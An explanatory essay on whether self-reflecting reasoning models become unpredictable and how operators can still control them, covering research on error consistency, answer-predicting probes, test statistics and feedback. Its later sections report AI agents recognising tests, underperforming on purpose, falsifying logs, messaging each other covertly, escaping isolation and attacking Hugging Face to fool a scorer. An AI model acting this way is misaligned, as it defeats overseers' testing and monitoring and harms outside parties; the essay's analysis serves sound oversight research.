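Yampolskiy's argument about superintelligence also applies to chess, because a weak player who could predict all of a strong program's moves wouldn't be weak. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that a programmer who writes a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves unaided. But even a weak player can predict that the program will win. As a program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

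*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you assign a probability to every move it could make. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue, because a move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, while Deep Blue has probably found something you missed.

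This kind of prediction depends on knowing what the program is meant to do and that it does it well. Someone who didn't know that Deep Blue's programmers had built it to win would have no reason to expect it to win. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so even a perfect player can't surprise them.

The same distinction applies to reasoning models. When a model that is good at arithmetic multiplies two ten-digit numbers, anyone with a calculator can predict its answer, even though nobody could guess the exact wording of its chain of thought. Sutskever also expected future systems not to get confused. If he is right, their conclusions should become easier to predict for anyone who has another way to find the right answer.

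Longer reasoning makes the exact text harder to predict, if only because there are more tokens to predict and more chances for rounding differences to change one. The more interesting question is whether it also makes the final answer harder to predict.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and looked at how much a model's answers vary when it attempts the same task many times.

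They used a standard way of dividing errors into two parts. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias, which is a consistent mistake. A scale that reads too high on some days and too low on others has variance, which is disagreement between one reading and the next. For a model:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

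Suppose a model gets a particular question right with probability p, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average score is p, which is 1 − p below a perfect score, so the bias² is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p). The two add up to an error of 1 − p, which is how often the model is wrong. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this error, so with this scoring, the error-incoherence on a single question equals p, the model's accuracy.

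| How often the model is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Best possible forecast of "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | correct 99% of the time |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | correct 90% of the time |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | correct 50% of the time |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | correct 90% of the time |

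The last column assumes that the forecaster knows p but nothing about the particular run. The model that is right 90% of the time has a higher error-incoherence than the one that is right half the time, yet its results vary less and are much easier to forecast. The models that are right 90% and 10% of the time are equally easy to forecast, although their error-incoherences are 0.9 and 0.1. A model with high error-incoherence can therefore be predictable. High error-incoherence means that when the model fails on a run, it doesn't fail that way on every run.

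Multiple-choice questions also allow variation among wrong answers. One measure of error adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the correct probabilities, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If a model spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options of a four-option question, and each answer counts as a probability of 1 for the chosen option, its error is 2 and its variance is 2/3, so its error-incoherence is one third. If it always chose the same wrong option, its error-incoherence would be 0. Hägele and colleagues used a similar measure based on logarithms for their main multiple-choice results, and found the same general pattern with both.

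### Longer runs and less consistent mistakes

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all of which are reasoning models from 2025. Between them, the models attempted four kinds of task:

| Task | What the model has to do | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science | probability given to wrong options |
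| MMLU | answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | probability given to wrong options |
| SWE-bench Verified | fix 500 problems in real software | tests that the repaired software fails |
| Model-Written Evals | answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether it would resist being switched off | answers that differ from the one labelled as safe |

They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt and ran each version three times. The variation they measured on these two benchmarks therefore comes from both the changes to the prompt and the random choice of tokens.

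First, the researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence was higher for questions with longer reasoning in all four kinds of task. On GPQA, the relationship was almost identical for every size of Qwen3, even though the larger models were more accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on nearly every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

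Models also reason longer about harder questions, and they get more of those wrong. Difficulty might therefore explain the whole pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. On both benchmarks, the longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, while the two groups had similar average accuracy or scores.

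The similar accuracy suggests that the answers really did vary more. Suppose a model answers two questions. In short attempts, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. In long attempts, it gets each right half the time. Its accuracy is 50% in both cases, but its error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. Someone who knew the model's record could predict whether each short attempt would be right, but could only guess for the long ones.

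This is the clearest support for Sutskever's claim in the experiments on language models. It shows that unusually long reasoning goes with less consistent answers, but not that the length causes the inconsistency. A model might write more in the attempts where it has run into trouble, and that trouble could also make its answers less consistent.

### Making a model reason for longer

Many commercial models have a setting, called a reasoning budget, that controls how much they reason. Hägele and colleagues varied this setting on GPQA, from low to high for the OpenAI models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. The comparison of naturally long and short attempts might have led us to expect an increase in error-incoherence instead.

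Varying the reasoning budget is closer to a proper experiment on the effect of length, because the researchers choose the budget before the model starts. But the companies haven't published how these settings work, so a larger budget might change more than the number of tokens. The budget's effect was also much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

Hägele and colleagues think the improvement probably comes from the models going back and correcting their mistakes more effectively. If so, self-checking makes a model's answers more consistent, which is the reverse of premise 1. They did not test this explanation directly, and they cite work by Feng and colleagues suggesting that current models correct their errors very ineffectively.

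*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a cruder way to lengthen reasoning. The experimenters used the word "Wait" to make small versions of DeepSeek-R1 continue past the point where they would have stopped. They measured the entropy of the models' output on two sets of mathematics problems. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.

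The entropy increased as the models reasoned for longer. Accuracy also improved at first, but past a certain point it fell and the entropy rose sharply. According to *Does Thinking More always Help?*, even the early improvement came largely from randomness rather than real corrections. More varied answers can help a model that has settled on a wrong answer, because some of its attempts may then be right.

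These results seem to conflict with those for reasoning budgets, but the experiments differed in two ways. First, entropy measures all variation, while error-incoherence measures only the share of the error that variation causes, so a model can become more varied without that share increasing if its consistent mistakes increase too. Second, forcing a model to continue after it has finished may put it in a situation that its training didn't prepare it for. Hägele and colleagues similarly say that adding "Wait" may not reproduce what happens when a model reasons for a long time by itself.

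The effect of longer reasoning on predictability therefore seems to depend on what makes it longer. Naturally long attempts are less consistent, larger reasoning budgets usually make mistakes slightly more consistent, and repeatedly prompting the model to continue makes its output more varied.

### Larger models

Sutskever's chess example suggests that AI also becomes less predictable as it becomes more capable. Hägele and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing different sizes of the same model. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions. On the hardest, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, although they describe this trend as noisy.

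Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of question. On the hardest questions, consistent mistakes (bias) fell faster with model size than inconsistent ones (variance), so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20 on a set of hard questions, and a larger model has 0.10 and 0.15. Error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.60, even though variance falls by a quarter.

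Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 models showed similar patterns, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence didn't rise with model size on the hardest MMLU questions. In an analysis of the Qwen3 results, error-incoherence was more strongly related to reasoning length than to model size.

### Averaging over several answers

If runs differ by chance, combining their answers should cancel some of the differences. The average of E independent answers, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/E. The bias stays the same, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every answer shares.

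Hägele and colleagues checked this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers and compared the groups. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as the formula predicts, and error-incoherence fell with it.

For example, take the model that is right half the time, with a bias² of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25:

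| Answers averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

An average of 25 answers is very easy to predict, even though each answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, for the same reason that the share of heads in a million tosses is predictable. Averaging makes results more consistent but not necessarily better, because the average may still be wrong.

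Averaging is also harder to use when a model acts. A user can combine 25 answers to a science question, but an agent can't send 25 versions of an email and average them. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions are often irreversible, so errors can accumulate across steps. An operator might still combine several proposed actions before the agent carries one out.

### Objections to the study

Critics argued that comparing attempts at the same question doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. For some questions, short arguments may support only one answer, while long arguments can support several. In a question about a chemical reaction, for example, the obvious rule might lead to option B, while an argument that considers exceptions could end at B, C or D. Long attempts would then vary more because of the question, and any model or person might show the same pattern.

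If the pattern comes from the questions, that would weaken the claim that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent, and the pattern would give no support to the idea that self-reflection makes a mind unpredictable. Someone who only wants to forecast the answer could still treat an unusually long chain of thought as a sign that the answer is uncertain.

Error-incoherence doesn't have to rise with difficulty, which answers the simpler objection that the main result is obvious because harder tasks lead to more random mistakes. If a model's accuracy on every question fell from 90% to 50%, its error-incoherence under right-or-wrong scoring would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Whether it rises or falls depends on how the mistakes are distributed. For example, it would rise from 0 to 0.5 if a model always got nine easy questions right and a tenth wrong, but got each of ten hard questions right half the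 time.

Other critics objected to the word "incoherence", which Hägele and colleagues originally used for the measure. In ordinary language, an incoherent person contradicts themselves or pursues conflicting goals, and the measure doesn't directly test for either. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, while an excellent model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 has one of 0.999. Variation can also be a good strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best way to play against a strong opponent is to choose at random.

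The researchers accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and changed it to "error-incoherence". They explained that they had measured only whether a model's mistakes are consistent between attempts, not how many it makes or whether the mistakes within one attempt fit together. In a small survey, also in the paper, one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. But the second group was judging how well each one's behaviour fitted a single set of goals, not whether it would make the same mistake twice.

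Critics also thought the paper exaggerated the effect of size, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the comparisons. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and describe the increase in error-incoherence with longer reasoning as their most robust finding.

Another criticism is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent repairing a program might forget an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier. It might never open the file that would have revealed the danger. Or it might have all the relevant information and still make the wrong choice. All three could appear as variance, but they need different remedies. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix the first but would not fix the third. Researchers could sort the failures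 by repeating the instruction in some attempts and checking which mistakes disappear.

The summary also suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Its example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Critics replied that mistakes on multiple-choice tests are very weak evidence about far more capable systems. The researchers agreed that they had overstated some implications and revised the wording, but they still think measured trends are a better guide to such systems than thought experiments. Their method requires a known right answer, so it can't easily measure consistency in open-ended work.

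### Predicting the answer before the reasoning ends

In all these comparisons, the forecaster knows only a model's past results. A forecaster who can also read the model's activations may know the answer long before the model writes it.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. They compared three methods:

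- **Probe:** A small program, trained on earlier examples, reads the model's activations up to that point and gives a probability for each option.
- **Forced answer:** The researchers make the model answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- **Monitor:** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and reports which answer it has reached, if any.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require the model to recall facts, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor became accurate only later. In 215 of 522 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident at the first step and never fell below that level. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence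 in option B stayed above 90% throughout.

An outside reader might have been able to predict these answers despite the monitor's slow start. Boppana and colleagues told the monitor to give no answer if the text hadn't yet reached one, so that it wouldn't solve the question itself. A forecaster has no such restriction, and anyone who knows the meaning of "New World Order" could have predicted the model's choice from the question alone.

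On GPQA questions, by contrast, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved gradually, at about the same rate. The initial activations apparently didn't contain the answer in a form the probe could read, and the model had to work it out. Some MMLU questions were like this too. In one about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that was right for an older version of the language. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

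The researchers also tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could usually predict the largest model's answer earlier than the smaller models'. This is the opposite of what the chess example suggests. A more capable model is more likely to know the answer already, so its reasoning has less effect on the result. On harder questions, a capable model might have to work out the answer as it reasons.

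The probe was well calibrated, so Boppana and colleagues could also use it to end the reasoning early. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted the model's answer even earlier, at the last token before it began to reason. They tested five small Gemma and Qwen models without special reasoning training on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they averaged the activations from 500 training questions separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They then used the direction given by the difference between the two averages to predict the answers to 500 new questions.

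They used the AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well this separated the two answers. The AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model on questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism or whether a social action was acceptable, and ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on questions about sports. The models sampled their tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so the wording of their reasoning could vary, but the answer was largely predictable before they wrote any of it.

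Predictions were worst for logical deduction, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on this task. In another test, Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with three dots. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the written reasoning often had little influence on the result.

In both studies, the answer was easiest to predict when the reasoning contributed least to it. When the reasoning contributed more, the forecaster had to follow more of it to predict the answer. This fits computational irreducibility, the idea that some calculations have no shortcut, though a probe's failure doesn't show that no better method exists. It also makes Sutskever's claim more precise: reasoning can make an answer harder to predict for someone who hasn't done the same work, for example by running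 a copy of the model, and hasn't found the right answer another way.

These predictions were about choices between two or four options. An early prediction that a model will choose B doesn't reveal how it will justify its choice. Neither study shows that a probe could predict a long essay or the actions of an agent over several hours.

### Self-reflection or length

Premise 1 is about self-reflection, but most of these experiments measure the length of reasoning. A long chain of thought may contain many self-checks, or it may be a long calculation without any.

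In one attempt to separate the two, Hägele and colleagues divided the number of times Qwen3 wrote "Wait" by the length of its reasoning and compared this ratio with error-incoherence. They found no clear relationship on GPQA, but on MMLU, questions with a higher ratio had higher error-incoherence at every model size. They suggested that this might reflect excessive caution, but did not investigate further.

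Uncertainty could cause both self-checking and inconsistency, so the MMLU result doesn't show that the first causes the second. Boppana and colleagues found evidence that models check themselves more when they are uncertain. They counted the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered an answer, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the MMLU runs where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other MMLU runs.

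They also examined whether such steps come before or after a change in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a change as before one. For GPT-OSS, the order seemed reversed, as if writing the reconsideration helped change the answer. The results depended heavily on how large a change the researchers counted and how many steps they looked ahead. Reconsiderations rarely fix a wrong answer, so they may have little effect on the outcome in either direction.

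The experiment in *Does Thinking More always Help?* can't separate the effects of reflection and length either, because every added "Wait" both prompted the model to reflect and made its reasoning longer.

Another experiment by Hägele and colleagues shows that mistakes can become less consistent over a long process without any self-reflection. They trained very small networks (47,000 to 5 million weights) to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. At each step, the network received its current position as a string of digits and produced the next move. It wrote no chain of thought and had no record of its earlier moves. It used greedy decoding, so the variation came from the 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence still rose with the number of steps, although it levelled off in the smaller networks once they could no longer follow the right path.

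These networks are far simpler than a reasoning model, so self-reflection could still have an effect of its own in language models. To measure it, researchers could stop a model partway through a problem and continue its reasoning in different ways, adding the same number of tokens each time. In some runs the model would review its earlier steps, and in others it would work on a new part of the problem or copy out irrelevant text. If the final answers varied more after the reviews than after the other continuations, self-reflection would be making the model less predictable. Nobody seems to have done this experiment.

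## What it would take to control a system that reasons about itself

A bank that uses a reasoning model to answer its customers doesn't need to know the wording of every reply in advance. It needs the model to quote the right interest rates and never move money without permission. Premise 4 implies that the bank can't be sure of even this much, because nobody can control what nobody can predict. But a thermostat controls a room without a weather forecast, and an operator can control a language model in at least four ways:

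| Kind of control | What the operator does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | runs the model once in a safe setting, checks the result, then runs it again for real | determinism, and a record of every input |
| Hard limits | makes some outputs or actions impossible | a barrier with no gaps |
| Repeated testing | estimates how often the model fails | tests that resemble real use |
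| Feedback | watches the model at work and corrects or stops it | fast detection, and mistakes that people can undo |

Only exact replay needs determinism, and none of these methods needs a forecast of every output.

### Exact replay and hard limits

Replay comes closest to deterministic control, because a trial run takes the place of a forecast. Exact replay is difficult, since rounding varies on a busy server and the websites an agent visits change between runs. Even if the bank checks the model's reply to one customer and can reproduce it exactly, the bank still doesn't know how the model will answer the next customer. If it only wants to send the reply it has checked, it can save the text instead of running the model again. Replay is more useful after a failure, when an engineer can reproduce the mistake, change one thing and see whether the mistake disappears.

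Hard limits can apply to single tokens. In the earlier example, a model gave "tea" a probability of 0.665, "coffee" 0.245 and "cocoa" 0.090. If a café has run out of coffee, its software can set the score of "coffee" to minus infinity before the random draw, so that no seed or temperature can produce it. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the remaining exponentials add up to 7.389 + 1 = 8.389. The probability of "tea" becomes 7.389 ÷ 8.389 = 0.881 and that of "cocoa" 0.119.

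Programmers use this method to make a model answer in a valid format. Suppose the answer has to be a date such as 2026-10-07, and each character is one token. After "2026-", the software allows only 0 or 1, and after "2026-1" it allows only 0, 1 or 2. At every step it discards the tokens that can't lead to a valid date. The software doesn't restrict the chain of thought, but the answer will be a valid date unless the model reaches its token limit before finishing it. The date may still be wrong, because the method guarantees only the format.

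Limits on permissions do the same for actions, because the software that carries out an agent's requests can block them. An agent without access to the payments system can't send money, even if it has concluded that it should. The halting problem is no obstacle, because the software blocks the action for every agent and doesn't have to determine which ones would misuse it. However, this also prevents the agent from making legitimate payments.

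### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose a model fails at a task with an unknown probability p, and 300 independent runs produce no failures. If p were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and it would be lower for any higher p. We can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence.

For n successful runs, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n:

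| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, but 300 tests can't establish that. One failure in those tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

This calculation treats each run as a matter of chance, so random variation between runs doesn't invalidate it. Determinism can even make testing harder, because 300 runs of a deterministic model on the same prompt give identical results and count as only one test. The prompts have to vary and be a fair sample of the ones people will send, which an attacker's prompts are not. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trick that always works, 300 randomly chosen prompts will miss it 74% of the time, while an attacker needs to find it only once.

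A perfect score also applies only to the situation the testers chose. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If the 0% came from 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as 3%. In different tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

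### Feedback and delay

Feedback can reduce the number of failures that remain after testing. If a model makes a harmful mistake in 1% of uses, and a monitor stops 90% of those mistakes before they take effect, 1,000 remain in a million uses instead of 10,000. The monitor only has to detect mistakes as they occur, not predict them, but somebody has to act on the alarm.

On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If the agent took one action every ten seconds, it had time for 90 actions before the alarm and about 900 more before the run ended.

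Feedback works for a thermostat because a room cools slowly enough for it to keep up, but detecting the theft of a file doesn't undo it. For irreversible actions, the operator can combine feedback with a hard limit, so that the software holds each request until somebody approves it. The operator then has to know in advance which actions are irreversible, which is much easier than predicting which actions the agent will attempt.

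Premise 4 is still partly true, because control always relies on some prediction, such as that a barrier will hold or that a model will fail about as often in use as it did in tests. A model that reasons about its situation could make the second prediction wrong.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. No number of laboratory tests could have shown how much such a car polluted on the road.

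Suppose a language model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes all 300 tests, only 30 of those passes show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is nearly 10% instead of 1%. If it recognises all 300, the tests give no bound for ordinary use. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised.

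Predictable systems can have this problem too. Volkswagen's software didn't examine its own thinking. It followed a fixed rule, and anyone who had read the rule could have predicted what the car would do. But engineers had to write that rule, whereas a reasoning model might learn to recognise tests that nobody taught it about.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published evidence that this can happen. They studied a stage in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that came before any safety training and rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks. They gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it does what people intend. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the share of runs in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such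 a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, although the training included no alignment tests. In the finished o3, such remarks influenced how often the model misbehaved.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work, beyond anything in the task's scenario. In one run, a model given an impossible programming task considered whether hidden tests would expose its workaround. Metagaming became more common during the training, even on a task where the chains of thought stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

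Later training reduced metagaming on one task and increased it on another. On a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned to leave its reasoning about graders out of the text. On a task where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

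Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, though rarely. In samples of recent traffic, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These rates come from different models, so they don't show that one product does it more than the other.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly asked 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. Some of the judgments depended on writing style. For example, all the models tended to classify text by one of the Claude models as real use, which Li and colleagues partly corrected for. The experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would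 consider the possibility unprompted or act differently if it did.

A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose activations can be inspected. In every model, a simple measurement of the activations distinguished test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the activations hardly predicted which answers did contain one. Someone who reads only the text could therefore miss a signal inside the network. But test questions also differ from ordinary messages in subject and style, so the signal may reflect only those differences.

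Evaluators already treat this as a practical problem. Heidari and colleagues mention one who declined to assess the alignment of an advanced model because the model frequently referred to being tested, which would have made the results unreliable. Such results could understate or overstate the danger. As Li and colleagues point out, a model might behave worse in a test than it otherwise would because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

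Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by basing them on real requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour from a simulation that uses Codex traffic. Researchers can also change the activations connected with awareness of a test, and Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which this altered models' behaviour. Hard limits with no gaps work whether or not the model suspects a test.

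### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a large group of agents during a test of their hacking skills. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

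OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness. The agent proves success by submitting a secret piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they downloaded software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. On 8 July, one agent began to leave messages in the store by creating folders whose names were the messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

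Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But in their chains of thought, they assumed that an automatic scorer would read each run's record and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check, and the calculated flags would have passed. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Some searched for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and on 11 July they managed to run their own code on its servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

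Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. Someone who knew that figure could have predicted an individual agent's choice with over 90% accuracy and still had no control over it. Exact replay wouldn't have provided control either, because an agent that had joined the attack would have joined it again with the same inputs and random numbers. In the terms of the research on error-incoherence, the agents' behaviour looks more like a shared, consistent mistake than random variation between runs.

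The safeguards failed for more ordinary reasons. The barrier between the agents had a gap because the designers of the software store hadn't built it to keep users apart. The feedback that stopped the attack came from the victim, Hugging Face, which cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the break-in. The 3/n rule also requires independent runs, but these agents read one another's messages and took on tasks from one another. Tests of isolated agents might be of little help in predicting what 1,200 of them will do together.

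The investigators couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. Some agents had also learned to make the log show one command while the computer ran another. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained these falsified entries, all apparently small trials. An operator who relies on replay therefore has to prevent the agent from tampering with the recording.

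The agents reasoned about themselves in the sense that they considered what a scorer would see of their work. One of them wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI had kept the chains of thought, which gave the investigators most of what they know about the agents' motives. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out deception.

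### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

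GPT-6.1 Astra's faults recurred often enough for OpenAI to measure them, and fixing the seed would only have made each one exactly repeatable. OpenAI kept control of the release by comparing rates of misbehaviour with a standard, without having to predict any particular act. Astra's predecessor scored 0% on the hacking test, but that evidently didn't settle how Astra would behave, so each version needs its own tests. According to Mint, Jain said the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

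After the agent reached the chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, and that it released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI had meant the September agent to work offline too, so the new limit's effectiveness depends on whether it also has gaps.

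### Escape as self-government

An AI system might also escape control by governing itself and acting on its own aims. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained self-government in terms of desires about one's own desires. An addict may want a drug but also want not to act on that desire. If she takes the drug anyway, she acts on a desire she rejects, and her will isn't free. If she resists because she wants to be someone who resists, she governs herself. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires wins.

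Like the idea behind premise 1, Frankfurt's account gives a special role to a mind's view of itself, but it doesn't require unpredictability. Frankfurt accepted that earlier causes might fully determine both a person's desires and her attitude to them. Even if the addict's husband knows that she will resist this time, the choice is still her own. His account is a form of compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world.

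Opponents of compatibilism argue that in a deterministic world, a person's choice follows from the laws of nature and events before her birth, neither of which was up to her. Compatibilists answer that the choice was up to her if it depended on her deliberation, so that she would have chosen differently if she had seen better reasons to. Chance wouldn't obviously give her more freedom. Raising a language model's temperature, for example, makes its choices more random without making them more its own.

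Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some AI agents already have what he calls functional free will. He sets three conditions: the agent acts on intentions, has genuine alternatives and controls what it does. One of his examples is Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft and sets its own goals. The other is an imaginary killer drone named Spitenik. He argues that we can't make sense of what they do without assuming that they have goals and choose between options. This doesn't require them to break the chain of physical causes, as he explained in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*

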